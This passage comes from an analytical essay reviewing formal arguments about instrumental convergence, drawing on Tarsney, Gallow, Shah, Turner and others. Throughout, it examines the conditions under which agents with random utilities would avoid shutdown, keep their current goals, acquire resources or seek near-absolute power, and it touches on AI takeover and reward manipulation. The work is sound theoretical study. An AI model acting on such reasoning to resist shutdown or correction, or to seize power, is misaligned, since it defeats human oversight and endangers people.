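Suppose the weaker position offers only the lottery (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) over outcomes A, B and C. The stronger position offers (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and also lets the agent move up to 0.1 of the probability from some outcomes to others. Swapping A and B puts the weaker lottery at the centre of the stronger region. If we rescale the agent's utilities to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, the stronger position is better exactly when *u*(A) − *u*(B) is less than ¼. An agent that cares only about A still chooses the weaker position, so convergence isn't absolute. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, a random agent chooses the stronger position with probability 7/12 (about 58%). When the middle outcome's utility is between ¼ and ¾, the orbit splits evenly between the two positions, so the majority for the stronger position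 comes entirely from other orbits.

Tarsney uses a different example to show that convergence isn't absolute, comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a coin toss between two others. That example doesn't fit the definition, because the mixtures of two outcomes form a line, and a line has no interior in the space of all lotteries. If lines did count, Proposition 4 would be false. For instance, if we extended the line of lower lotteries in the up-or-down example to (5/12, 5/12, 1/6), the copy of the upper lottery would be strictly between the two ends, but a random agent would still be equally likely to go up or down.

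### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that these definitions cover several of the goals that Omohundro and Bostrom list. Survival is the simplest case. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so only one lottery is available to it. If it could have got the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority too.

It is an idealisation to assume that idling leads to the same lottery as being destroyed, because people may treat an idle machine differently from a destroyed one. Inclusion also fails if the outcomes record whether the agent survived, because a surviving agent can't bring about an outcome in which it was destroyed at the start. Lacking that outcome matters to a robot that wants to be off, though not to the chess robot.

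A similar argument applies to **information**. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and the agent can choose only one door. Without looking, it has a 50% chance of the prize whichever it chooses. If it can look first, it can guarantee that it gets the prize, guarantee that it doesn't, or ignore what it sees and keep the 50% chance. Looking adds lotteries without removing any. The same is true of free information in general, since the agent can always act as it would have without it. As Tarsney notes, this is close to a theorem published by I. J. Good in 1966, which shows that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

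Both arguments assume that the agent can ignore what it learns. Gallow describes a case where it can't. A predictor that is never wrong gives an agent 100 paperclips if it foresees that the agent will later hand one back, and none otherwise. The agent wants only paperclips, and it chooses whichever act it would be most glad to learn that it had chosen. If it knows the prediction, it will keep any paperclips it has, because handing one back is no longer evidence that it was given the 100. The predictor will have foreseen this and given it nothing. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand one back and keep 99. An agent that foresees all this will give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and end up with 9. Cases like this don't arise in Tarsney's trees, where the chances never depend on what the agent will choose later.

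**All-purpose resources** such as money, energy and computing power are the least secure case. If they make an agent more effective at whatever it wants, they expand its set of lotteries in every direction, as interiority requires. Tarsney admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". The resource must raise the highest probability the agent can give to each outcome and lower the lowest. Money probably does this for many outcomes, but not for an outcome in which the agent never had money. Gallow points out that having more options takes more effort to think through and can provoke resentment and competition. In Tarsney's framework, thinking takes no effort. Resentment, however, would change the lotteries themselves, so an agent that gained options might lose some it had before.

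An agent might also have preferences about its own actions, such as an aversion to seeking power. Tarsney thinks this would prevent any goal from being absolutely convergent, because a strong enough aversion could outweigh any benefit. He suggests that the weaker results might still hold, since someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. This is reasonable, but the stronger such preferences are, the closer the probability that the agent seeks power is to one half.

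### Whether the results are trivial

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, such as defining it as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up. Birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are also useful in that sense if you give up nothing to have them, yet nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will use candles or dance. The definition Gallow criticizes makes power relative to the agent's own ends, which Tarsney's definitions don't mention. But the charge still has some force against Tarsney's definitions, because it is easy to prove that an agent does at least as well with more options.

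Tarsney concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary, but replies that we can also use them to work out what agents would give up for power. Suppose an agent can either keep its present position or take a gamble that leads to a bad outcome with probability *p* and otherwise to a more powerful position. If the new position is more powerful by interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes will take the gamble when *p* is small enough. If it is more powerful only by inclusion, some agents may take the gamble, but none would run any risk to move from the more powerful position to the less powerful one.

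Suppose an agent holds the lottery (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and could gain the ability to move 0.1 of the probability between outcomes. On a utility scale from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, this ability is worth exactly 0.1, because the agent will move that much probability from the worst outcome to the best. A bad outcome can lower its utility by at most 1. So every such agent will accept any risk below 10% of even its worst outcome to gain this ability, whatever else is true of its goals.

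An agent that can leave free candles in a drawer loses nothing by having them, so candles satisfy inclusion at best. An agent with no use for candles won't give up anything to get them. To satisfy interiority, candles would have to help with every possible goal. The propositions show how agents would behave if such a resource existed, but they don't show that one does, and its existence isn't trivial.

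Thorstad makes a related complaint about Turner and colleagues' measure. He says it is unsurprising that agents seek a better position from which to achieve their goals, and that an agent that wants to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales would do the same. The complaint also applies to Tarsney's definitions, because we can't infer what an agent will use power for from its willingness to take risks to get it.

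### Near-absolute power

The four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no definition can rank every pair and still be convergent in his sense. But this matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Its region would then be the whole triangle, including the corner with the outcome it wants most, so no other position can have a higher expected utility for any agent. Absolute power outranks every lesser position by inclusion, but by interiority it outranks only those in which the agent can't rule out any outcome.

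Nobody is likely to have absolute power, and it may be impossible if we describe outcomes in enough detail. Tarsney answers that expected utility changes gradually as the set of lotteries changes, so nearly absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with 99% probability has an expected utility of at least 0.99 on the scale from 0 to 1.

Whether the agent should try to get this power depends on how good its prospects already are. Suppose a failed attempt leads to its worst outcome. If its present prospects are worth 0.3, the attempt is worthwhile with a 31% chance of success, but if they are worth 0.95, the chance must be about 96%. Tarsney therefore makes exceptions for agents that can expect very good results without seeking power, and for cases where seeking it has serious drawbacks. He leaves it to future work to calculate how often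 a random agent would accept a high risk for a small chance of success, which depends on the distribution of utility functions. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

The prediction is much weaker for an agent among many others of similar ability. Today, even the most powerful people can't come close to absolute power, and those who pursue it take large risks and give up options such as a quiet private life. Such an agent is therefore choosing between a somewhat wider set of lotteries and a different set that includes the quiet life. Neither set contains the other, so Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply. If a relabelled copy of one fits strictly inside the other, Proposition 4 does apply, but it guarantees only that the odds are better than even, and the margin may be very small.

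## How the result depends on what counts as an outcome

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to outcomes of any kind. In the results on power so far, the agent's actions matter to it only because of the states or prizes they lead to. But an outcome could also be an action-observation history, the complete record of what the agent did and perceived at each step. When outcomes are defined this way, the preference orderings that favour power can cease to be the majority.

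### Why coherence alone excludes no behaviour

In 2018, Rohin Shah argued that coherence does not imply goal-directed behaviour. For any policy, however pointless, there is a utility function that assigns 1 to every history the policy could produce and 0 to all others. Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum possible. The policy therefore maximises expected utility, so it fits a coherent preference ordering over histories.

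One of Shah's examples is a robot that does nothing but twitch, because its motors are connected to a random number generator. The robot won't acquire resources or protect itself. If it breaks down, the history in which it breaks down at that moment also has utility 1.

The same construction makes the pizza eater from the money-pump example coherent, even though their preferences among slices are circular. If outcomes are histories, this person may most prefer the history in which they pay for three swaps and end up with the slice they started with. In that case they got what they wanted, so nobody has exploited them.

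Shah's original wording scored each step separately, giving the agent 1 point whenever it did what the policy would do. A commenter noticed that this can reward the wrong behavior if a policy ends its own history. Suppose a policy presses an off button at the first of ten steps, and would do nothing at the later steps if it were still running. An agent that presses the button gets 1 point, while an agent that does nothing at every step gets 9. Scoring whole histories instead avoids the problem.

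The construction proves that knowing only that an agent is coherent over histories doesn't rule out any behaviour. Shah also offers a more intuitive reason to doubt that coherence alone could make machines dangerous. In a world without chance, a machine that predicts everything perfectly never faces a real lottery, so coherence requires only that its ranking of outcomes has no cycles. The usual arguments about dangerous AI should work as well in that world as in ours, but it would be very strange if a ranking without cycles were enough to make a machine take over.

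None of this shows which behaviour is likely. Shah expects people to build goal-directed agents, but for reasons unrelated to the theorem. One critical reviewer accepted the construction but thought Yudkowsky had made a different claim, that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. Grace replied to Shah that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't guarantee it.

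### Counting complete histories

In two posts from 2021, Turner asked which first action most utility functions favour if utilities can be assigned to any history.

Consider a machine that outputs 0 or 1 at each of two steps. At the first step, 0 presses its off button and 1 leaves the button alone. At the second step, 0 switches a lamp off and 1 switches it on, but if the machine has pressed the button, its output does nothing. There are four histories:

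| First output | Second output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | shutdown |
| 0 | 1 | shutdown |
| 1 | 0 | machine on, lamp off |
| 1 | 1 | machine on, lamp on |

If the histories have four different utilities, there are 24 ways to assign them. The history with the highest utility begins with shutdown in 12 of these and with staying on in the other 12. The tie holds whatever the utilities are, because swapping the utilities of the first and third histories, and those of the second and fourth, turns any utility function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on, and vice versa. So neither first action has a majority in any orbit.

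Turner's general result has the same proof. If the environment involves no chance and the same number of histories follow each action, there is no instrumental convergence for utility functions over complete histories. Turner says the resulting behaviour looks like random twitching. Each agent still has a best action, but knowing that the agent is coherent doesn't help anyone predict that action.

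The tie depends on counting the machine's outputs after it has shut down, which is an odd feature of the example. The two shutdown histories differ only in a signal to a disconnected lamp. Turner makes the same assumption in the posts, where an agent that "dies" keeps choosing actions that no longer affect what it observes.

If shutdown ends the history instead, there are three histories, and two of them begin with staying on. By the earlier formula, two thirds of an orbit with distinct utilities favour staying on. With ten steps instead of two, 512 histories begin with staying on and one begins with shutdown, so the share is 512/513, or 99.8%. This seems the better way to model shutdown, because a real machine that is off doesn't output anything. Even agents with generic preferences over complete histories would then tend to avoid shutdown.

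The tie is more convincing for other kinds of power. A machine that is locked in a room or has no money can send as many different commands as a machine that controls a country, though most of its commands achieve nothing. If utilities can be assigned to any sequence of commands, the powerful machine has no more histories to choose from than the weak one. The same applies to a chatbot whose history is the text of a conversation. As long as the chatbot can keep writing after the customer leaves, it can write just as many different things as if the customer had stayed, so most utility functions give it no reason to keep the customer there.

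Chance can break the tie in either direction. Suppose that a machine that stays on has a 50% chance of seeing the lamp flicker at the second step, whatever it does, while a machine that shuts down always sees darkness. A machine that shuts down can choose either of two histories with certainty. One that stays on can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two possible histories. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, about 59% of such machines shut down, because doing so lets them choose their exact history. But if one of the six histories has utility 1 and the rest have 0, four of the six members of the orbit stay on. Turner doubted that chance would produce any interesting convergence, but noted that the answer depends on the details.

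### States, observations and histories

Turner's posts also compare complete histories with two less detailed kinds of outcome. An observation history records what the agent perceived but not its actions, and a state describes the world at one moment. Suppose the lamp machine runs for ten steps and its outputs count even after shutdown. It observes only the lamp while it is on, and darkness while it is off. The table shows how many outcomes follow each first action, and what share of an orbit with distinct utilities favours staying on.

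| What has utility | Outcomes after shutdown | Outcomes after staying on | Share that favours staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete history | 512 | 512 | 50% |
| Observation history | 1 | 512 | 99.8% |
| Final state | 1 | 2 | 67% |

The agent's environment is the same in all three rows. Observation histories give the strongest bias because a machine that is on can produce hundreds of different records of the lamp, while one that is off observes only darkness, whatever it outputs. The bias is weaker for final states because all those records end with the lamp either on or off.

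The numbers are much larger in Turner's own example, where the agent has a camera and fifty steps. Turner estimated that a randomly chosen utility function over observation histories is about 10¹¹⁷ times less likely to favour "death" than two atoms picked at random from the universe are to be the same atom. Preferences over observation histories lead to more power-seeking than preferences over states, but this effect disappears if the histories also record the agent's actions. People sometimes cite the result without this limit.

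A small change in the description can move an agent from one row to another. If the machine's camera also shows a log of its past outputs, its observation histories are as detailed as its complete histories, and the count is 512 to 512. Adding the log to the state has the same effect, because it splits a single state into many. Gallow calls a decision a "grand-world decision" when its outcomes are described so fully that no two acts can share one. Every decision is of this kind when the outcomes are complete histories.

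Saying that an agent cares about "the state of the world" is therefore too imprecise. In a world with reversible laws, exact states can contain a full record of how they came about. If the agent observes everything, each sequence of actions then leads to a different state, which Turner points out is essentially the same as the case of complete histories. Convergence requires many courses of action to lead to outcomes that the agent treats as the same. For example, a person who wants the lamp on usually doesn't care about the microscopic traces left by how they switched it on.

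### Whether this is an extra assumption

Shah and Turner disagreed about how to describe this dependence. Shah argued that coherence arguments need another assumption before they can predict anything, such as that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. Turner replied that coherence is sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent about. On this view, any coherence argument already has to specify what the preferences are over, so specifying it doesn't add an assumption.

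Shah thought the disagreement was mostly about the word "assumption". Turner and Shah both accepted that "a superintelligent AI will be coherent, so it will pursue convergent instrumental goals" is incomplete. Turner could start with an agent that has coherent preferences over states and derive the rest. Shah wanted an argument which concludes that there is a real chance people will build an agent that causes a catastrophe. That argument has to explain why the agent would have preferences over states.

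Turner's description is fine for the theorems, but Shah's is better for the four-step argument about future machines, because it shows that the first two premises may use "coherent" in different senses. If premise 1 means that advanced agents will be coherent over complete histories, it is true of every possible agent, but it is not generally true that most such preference orderings favor power. If it means that they will be coherent over states, the theorems support premise 2 in many environments, but premise 1 becomes a claim about what machines will care about.

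Money pumps can't establish that coherent agents are goal-directed. An agent with circular preferences loses something in a money pump only if it cares about what it ends up with and not about the trades themselves. If we defined coherence as being good at bringing about future outcomes, coherent agents would be goal-directed, but only by definition.

### World states, the distant future and resources

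The simplest proposal is that advanced agents will have preferences over world states. A reader discussing Shah's argument called this the natural interpretation of Yudkowsky's essay, since its examples of circular preferences only make sense if the agent doesn't care when or how it got something. Shah agreed that Yudkowsky probably meant this, but said it was an intuition that doesn't follow from the mathematics. Shah also doubted that it would be enough unless the states were very coarse and described only features that humans care about. The state of the world at one moment leaves out other things that matter to people, such as whether someone broke a promise to bring it about.

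Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences about **the distant future** from other preferences. An agent has such preferences if it chooses between courses of action based on what the world will be like afterwards, ideally long afterwards. It can care about several dates, such as the years 3000 and 4000, as long as what happens during the course of action doesn't affect the choice. Such an agent has an obvious use for power, because it can spend years on preparations that it values only for what they lead to.

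Byrnes argues that a capable agent could also have other preferences. People understand "going to the football game" as a single idea, though it includes actions, expectations and events spread over several hours. A machine might similarly judge its plans by how well they fit the idea "the humans remain in control", as well as by how many paperclips they produce. It wouldn't rewrite itself to stop judging plans by human control, because a plan to do that would fit the idea badly.

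A critic answered that this was too vague to assess. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried and failed to define a similar property mathematically, and a powerful optimiser might find strange plans that satisfy a loose idea of human control. Byrnes replied that the aim was only to rebut the claim that such an agent is impossible, and has since become somewhat more sceptical that the approach will work. Byrnes has seen no good argument that, as some people expect, even a weak preference about the distant future will override strong preferences about how to behave as agents become smarter and reflect more.

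John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, starts from resources. In a real-time strategy game, players with enough time can build, destroy and move almost anything, so the long-run state of the game depends mainly on a few resource counts. Wentworth suggests that in the world, similarly, only a few of the things an agent can affect nearby make a difference far away, so agents that want to control distant things will compete for those few. This is a claim about the environment, and it could be true whatever any particular agent wants.

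Wentworth also wants to derive the concept of a resource from something more basic. Roughly, an agent makes decisions in many loosely connected situations, and resources are the small amount of information that connects them. Suppose a machine spends five units of energy to finish one job an hour sooner, and elsewhere delays a job by an hour to save three units. If an hour is worth the same to it in both places, it has wasted two units, and we can see this without knowing what the jobs are for. Turner thought the idea was promising, but warned that what counts as a resource depends on the situation. For example, money is useless to someone alone in Alpha Centauri.

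Coherence over resources therefore rules out some behaviour, but only if we assume, as in Shah's example, that the agent doesn't value particular trades for their own sake. It also concerns how efficiently an agent uses resources rather than how many it wants. A machine could finish a small job without wasting any energy and then stop. To conclude that it will gather more energy, we also need to know that more energy would help with most of the things it might want.

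### What real agents are likely to care about

Developers often reward outcomes, which is one reason to expect AI systems to have preferences about them. A defender of Yudkowsky's argument objected that Shah's construction misses the point, because training that grades later results will penalise strategies that go round in circles, even though some utility function over histories would make the circles ideal. This is a good argument, but as someone replied, it depends on a fact about training as well as on coherence. That fact is true, since developers already train models by checking whether a final answer is correct. But a reward at the end of a task is about the near future, and a system that wants its program to pass today's tests may have little use for power next year.

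Another commenter argued that physical limits also rule out most preferences over histories. A generic utility function gives each history an unrelated number, so the best policy has no pattern and the agent would have to look up each action in a table. Even with only two possible observations at each step, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ observation sequences after 1,000 steps, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Real agents therefore have to follow some compact rule, which makes counting all preferences over histories equally a poor guide to actual machines. But the rule needn't be about outcomes, since, as Shah noted, twitching at random is also very compact.

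Developers have reasons to reward conduct as well. A bank wants a trading system that makes money legally, and it may not trust the system to judge when breaking a rule would be worthwhile. The bank could train one agent to maximise profit, then train a second to copy it except where the first would break the law. This might roughly double the cost of training, and the first agent could be dangerous before anyone copied it. Another method, MONA, rewards an agent for immediate results and for a supervisor's approval of each action, which gives it less reason to manipulate its reward through plans that take several steps. But results are often easier to grade than conduct, because the bank knows its profit every day and a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

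Wentworth gives a different reason in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue about why difficult tasks might require dangerous plans. Wentworth considers a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, and expects most plans near the top to involve acquiring resources and choosing actions by their consequences. Wentworth also expects most of them to do this in ways that harm people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. The argument doesn't depend on the machine's goals, so it applies even to an "oracle" that only writes plans for people to carry out.

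Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the same argument would apply to winning a game of chess, where it is clearly wrong. Chess programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. Ngo guessed that it would also fail for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and asked why curing cancer should be different.

One reply was that chess and mathematics are isolated from the rest of the world, whereas founding a large company is not. Another was that nobody can write a complete plan for a long project in advance, because it would need a branch for every possible surprise. The plan therefore has to include something that works out what to do next as events happen, which is close to an agent that chooses by outcomes.

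These replies are reasons to think that machines running long projects in the real world will probably have preferences about outcomes. They don't imply that such machines will care about nothing else. Ngo asked how much agency the *first* machine able to do a given task will have, and a machine could be much better than people at medical research and still be comparatively bad at taking over the world.

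## What randomly chosen desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what an agent would choose if its desires were random. A utility function over "worlds", which are ways everything could turn out and can be as detailed as complete histories, represents those desires. Gallow counts an act as convergent if an agent with random desires would choose it from a menu of *n* acts with a probability above 1/*n*. This test is weak because an act can pass it and still be unlikely. For example, someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either.

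Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later, and towards keeping one's present desires. Only the last is on Bostrom's list. Gallow argues that the other two differ from a bias towards survival, resources or power.

### Small-world and grand-world decisions

In a grand-world decision, no two acts can lead to the same world, while in a small-world decision at least two can. Which kind an agent faces depends on how much the description of a world includes. Suppose an agent can pick any one of three prizes or let a machine pick one at random. If the description includes only the prize, no desires make the random draw better than all three direct picks, because the agent can take its favourite. If it also includes how the agent got the prize, an agent that enjoys surprises may like the draw best.

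Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision, every act is uniquely best under infinitely many possible desires. Shah's construction for histories works here too. A given act is uniquely best for an agent that assigns utility 1 to every world in which it chooses that act and 0 to the rest.

Gallow treats real decisions as grand-world because the real world contains every detail, and an agent might care about any of them. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π could take a break to put humanity's atoms to some other use, but we can't assume that it will, because it may prefer not to interrupt its calculations. This is a good reason to allow for preferences about how things happen, but a weaker reason to treat such preferences as typical, as his conditions on random desires do.

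### Three conditions on random desires

Gallow represents ignorance about an agent's desires with a probability distribution that meets three main conditions:

- **Equal expectation.** We expect every world to have the same utility, μ.
- **Symmetry.** A world's utility is as likely to exceed μ by any given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- **Independence.** Learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives no information about how much it likes the others.

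He also assumes that utilities vary continuously, so exact ties between different acts have probability zero. Independent draws from a single bell curve meet all these conditions, as do the independent uniform draws in earlier examples. Unlike permutation symmetry, these conditions allow some worlds to have more widely spread utilities than others. A permutation-symmetric prior, however, need not be symmetric about the mean or make utilities independent.

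### One-off choices

Gallow's Proposition 3 is that random desires are as likely to favour act A over act B as B over A, whatever the two acts are. His proof uses a tool from probability theory called characteristic functions, but a simpler argument also works:

1. Take any utility function *u* and reflect it about μ, so that each world's utility becomes 2μ − *u*(W).
2. By symmetry and independence, the reflected function is exactly as likely as the original.
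3. Reflection also turns each act's expected utility around μ. If A was worth μ + 3 and B was worth μ + 1, they are now worth μ − 3 and μ − 1.
4. Each function that favours A therefore has an equally likely partner that favours B, and vice versa.

In the earlier choice between A for certain and an equal chance of S, A or B, most agents with utilities 1, 0 and 0 in some order preferred the lottery, while most with 1, 1 and 0 preferred A. Reflection turns each kind of agent into the other, so if the two kinds are equally common, agents are evenly split between the lottery and A.

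Proposition 3 is consistent with the two-thirds majority for staying on in the shutdown example. The proposition is about comparisons between individual acts, each with fixed chances of leading to each world, whereas the agent in the example compared shutdown with the better of two outcomes.

**Leaving less to chance.** When there are three or more acts, some may be best more often than others even though every pair is evenly matched. Gallow shows this by assuming that every world's utility comes from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If an act leads to various worlds with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, our uncertainty about its expected utility has the standard deviation

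σ√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ if the act has a certain result, 0.71σ if it has two equally likely results, and 0.58σ if it has three. The expected utility of an act with many possible results averages over worlds the agent likes and worlds it dislikes, so it is usually close to μ. An act with a certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad by the agent's standard, so it is more often the best of several acts, and also more often the worst. Proposition 4 states that, in grand-world decisions with desires of this kind, an act is more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance.

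Gallow illustrates this with three acts whose expected utilities have the same mean but different spreads. The agent chooses the act with the widest spread about 38% of the time, and the other two about 33% and 29% of the time. The figures are similar for acts with one, two and three equally likely results, which the agent chooses 37.5%, 32.4% and 30.1% of the time, respectively.

The effect depends heavily on whether the utilities of different worlds are independent. If they are, the expected utility of an act with 100 equally likely results has only a tenth of the spread it has for an act with one certain result. But those 100 worlds may share a feature that matters to the agent, such as whether it kept a promise. If their utilities have a correlation of 0.9 with one another and none with those of other acts' worlds, the spread is 95% of that for an act with one certain result, and the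 bias nearly disappears.

In a grand-world decision with *n* acts, random desires give each act at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen (Proposition 5), which limits how confidently we can predict the choice. The minimum is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four. This bound comes from the case of an act that leaves so much to chance that its expected utility is almost exactly μ. Such an act is best only if all *n* − 1 rivals fall below μ, and each does so with probability ½. Other acts have at least the same chance of being best, because beating one rival is evidence that an act has a high expected utility and will beat the next.

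The bound weakens quickly as the number of acts grows, and is about 0.2% with ten acts. Proposition 3 also implies an upper limit, because an act cannot be the best of several more often than it beats any one of the others. So no one-off act, including an attempt to gain power, is best under more than half of random desires.

Gallow sees no general connection between leaving less to chance and the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may not be able to predict what it will choose afterwards. If it is novel and disruptive, its survival may make the future less predictable than its destruction would. Even if a world without humans were more predictable, a plan to eliminate them might depend on how they responded, which would be hard to predict. These are reasonable doubts about the steps an agent might take to gain power. But once an agent has more control over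 its surroundings, it can choose plans with more certain results, so a bias towards leaving less to chance could favour having power even if it discourages the steps needed to gain it.

### Taking a prize or waiting

An agent may not stick to a plan that has several steps. A resolute agent chooses the best overall plan at the start and follows it, even if another choice looks better later. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later step and chooses its first step accordingly. The agent that gave up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a prediction was sophisticated, because it knew it would otherwise refuse to hand one back. A resolute agent in its place would not give up paperclips to stay ignorant. It would hand back one as planned and keep 99. An agent that can bind itself, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, can behave like a resolute one.

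In Gallow's game, an agent can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Suppose there are five prizes, *a* to *e*, and an agent that waits four times gets *e*. The result of each of the five plans is certain, so none leaves more to chance than another. If the utilities of the five resulting worlds are drawn from the same bell curve, each world is equally likely to be the agent's favourite.

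A resolute agent compares the five plans. Only one plan takes *a* on the first day, so the agent waits with probability 80%. A sophisticated agent compares *a* with the prize it would choose if it waited, which is the best of the other four. Prize *a* has a 50% chance of beating any one of them, but only a 20% chance of beating all four, so this agent also waits with probability 80%.

The two kinds of agent have equally strong biases in this game and in many others, although Gallow says there is no reason to expect this. If an expected-utility maximiser keeps the same desires, and its chances don't depend on anyone predicting its choices, reasoning backwards leads it to the plan it would have picked at the start.

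### Keeping one's desires

The bias towards keeping desires works in a similar way. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it gets *a* or *b*. It can keep its desires and then choose between the two, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Half of randomly chosen desires favour *b*, and agents with these desires keep them. The other half favour *a*, and agents with these don't mind whether they keep them, since they get *a* either way. If the indifferent agents toss a coin, 75% of all agents keep their desires.

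In the grand-world version, the agent may also care whether its desires change. It then compares a world in which it changes its desires and gets *a* with the better of two worlds in which it keeps them. If the three utilities have the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, so he considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

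Gallow finds that an agent's desires more often favour keeping those desires than changing them, when the agent judges both futures by the desires it has now. This tendency has exceptions. One of his agents wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible, but each push of that button makes it want to push the right one instead. It will push the left button anyway, because keeping its goal would mean never acting on it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's claim is weaker than the one this paper rejects, because it describes a tendency rather than a requirement.

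### Russian roulette

Gallow denies that a bias towards more choices is a bias towards survival. In his counterexample, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. A bias towards more choices would favour roulette, which might lead to many further choices, over the option that guarantees survival.

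Suppose the agent can play at most two rounds. The game can then end in five ways, and we can draw a utility for each from the same bell curve. The three plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Chance of death | How often it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option at once | 0% | 36% |
| Play once, then take the safe option | 17% | 33% |
| Play twice | 31% | 31% |

More agents choose the safe plan than any other because its outcome is certain, but 64% play at least once. With many possible rounds, about three quarters play. Gallow says a sophisticated agent is more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option. This is true if the resolute agent is equally likely to choose any plan, as he assumes, but not if both agents maximise expected utility with the same desires.

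Gallow's example is unusual because taking the safe option ends the agent's choices. Outside the game, an agent that avoids a risk of death usually goes on to make other decisions. If we change the game to a single round and let every survivor choose among 100 further worlds, about three quarters of agents take the safe option, because death is now the main way to lose later choices. Gallow is right that self-preservation depends on the details of the decision, but his game is less typical than the modified one.

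### Why complete histories showed no bias

The bias towards later choices that Gallow finds is consistent with the earlier result that generic preferences over complete histories favour no first action, because the two results concern decision trees of different shapes. The earlier result assumes that equally many histories follow each first action, whereas in Gallow's game, taking a prize ends one branch while the other continues. Worlds in a grand-world decision can be as detailed as complete histories, and the utilities are just as unrestricted, so neither explains the difference.

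We can remove the bias by letting the agent keep pressing "take" or "wait" after the game is over, like the lamp machine after shutdown. If each record of button presses is a separate world, the five-prize game changes as follows.

| What happens after the agent takes a prize | Worlds that begin with taking *a* | Worlds that begin with waiting | Share of agents that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game and the record end | 1 | 4 | 80% |
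| The agent goes on pressing disconnected buttons | 8 | 8 | 50% |

In both versions, any two complete plans are equally likely to beat each other, as Proposition 3 requires. The bias comes from how many plans share a first step.

The number of choices that follow a step is therefore an unreliable measure of power. Gallow suggests that a machine might face fewer choices in a future without humans, since people and other agents force decisions on it. Similarly, if every set of answers counts as a separate world, a clerk who answers a hundred trivial questions a day has more plans to choose from than a ruler who makes one important decision.

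A reader of the draft that Gallow posted as *Instrumental Convergence?* argued that most agents with random desires would start by gaining resources or improving technology, and use the extra power later. Gallow replied that more plans might begin that way, which would favour such first steps, but that their results might also be less predictable, which would count against them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger.

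The reader answered that nearly all the best plans might begin by improving technology, even if any two particular plans were evenly matched. The reader proposed a case in which an agent can make small changes to a set of numbers that describe the world, and each change can be ten times as large if the agent first improves its technology. Neither bias applies in this case, because nothing is left to chance and the agent always has the same number of actions available. The reader still expected most agents to improve their technology first.

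That depends on whether the utilities of different states are independent. Suppose the agent can reach ten states with small changes or ten others with large ones. If the states' utilities are unrelated, half of agents favour each set. But agents usually value similar states similarly, which is why another commenter criticised Gallow's third condition. In the extreme case, the ten states reached by small changes are so alike that the agent values them equally, while the other ten are all different. By the earlier formula, 10/11 of agents then improve their technology first. Assuming independent utilities therefore leaves out one of the main advantages of power, that it can produce differences large enough to matter to an agent.

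### Gallow and Tarsney

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "grains of truth" but is mostly false. Tarsney, writing partly in reply, concludes that the claim about power contains "a non-trivial grain of truth". Their theorems are compatible, and the two mostly disagree about which decisions matter.

Tarsney's strongest results compare positions that share possible outcomes. In a grand-world decision, no world can follow two different acts, so the lotteries available after one act can't include those available after another. Nor can a relabelled copy of one act's set lie strictly inside a second act's set, because moving any probability to a world that the second act can't produce gives a lottery outside the second set. Of Tarsney's four definitions of power, only permuted inclusion can still rank the acts. It guarantees that agents are at least as likely to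 choose the more powerful position as the other, but the two choices may be equally likely. In the game with five prizes, it correctly ranks waiting above taking *a*.

Tarsney also assumes less about desires than Gallow does. To prove that no convergent ranking by power can cover every choice, he compares two abilities in a case with three outcomes. The first lets an agent rule out any one outcome and get an equal chance of the other two. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to outcomes it likes and 0 to the rest. If it likes two outcomes, it prefers the first ability, which has an expected utility of 1 instead of 4/5. If it likes only one, it prefers the second, which has an expected utility of 3/5 instead of 1/2. Tarsney's conditions allow either kind of agent to be far more common than the other,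 so they don't determine which ability random agents tend to prefer. Gallow's symmetry condition makes the two kinds equally common. With independent uniform utilities, two thirds of agents prefer the first ability.

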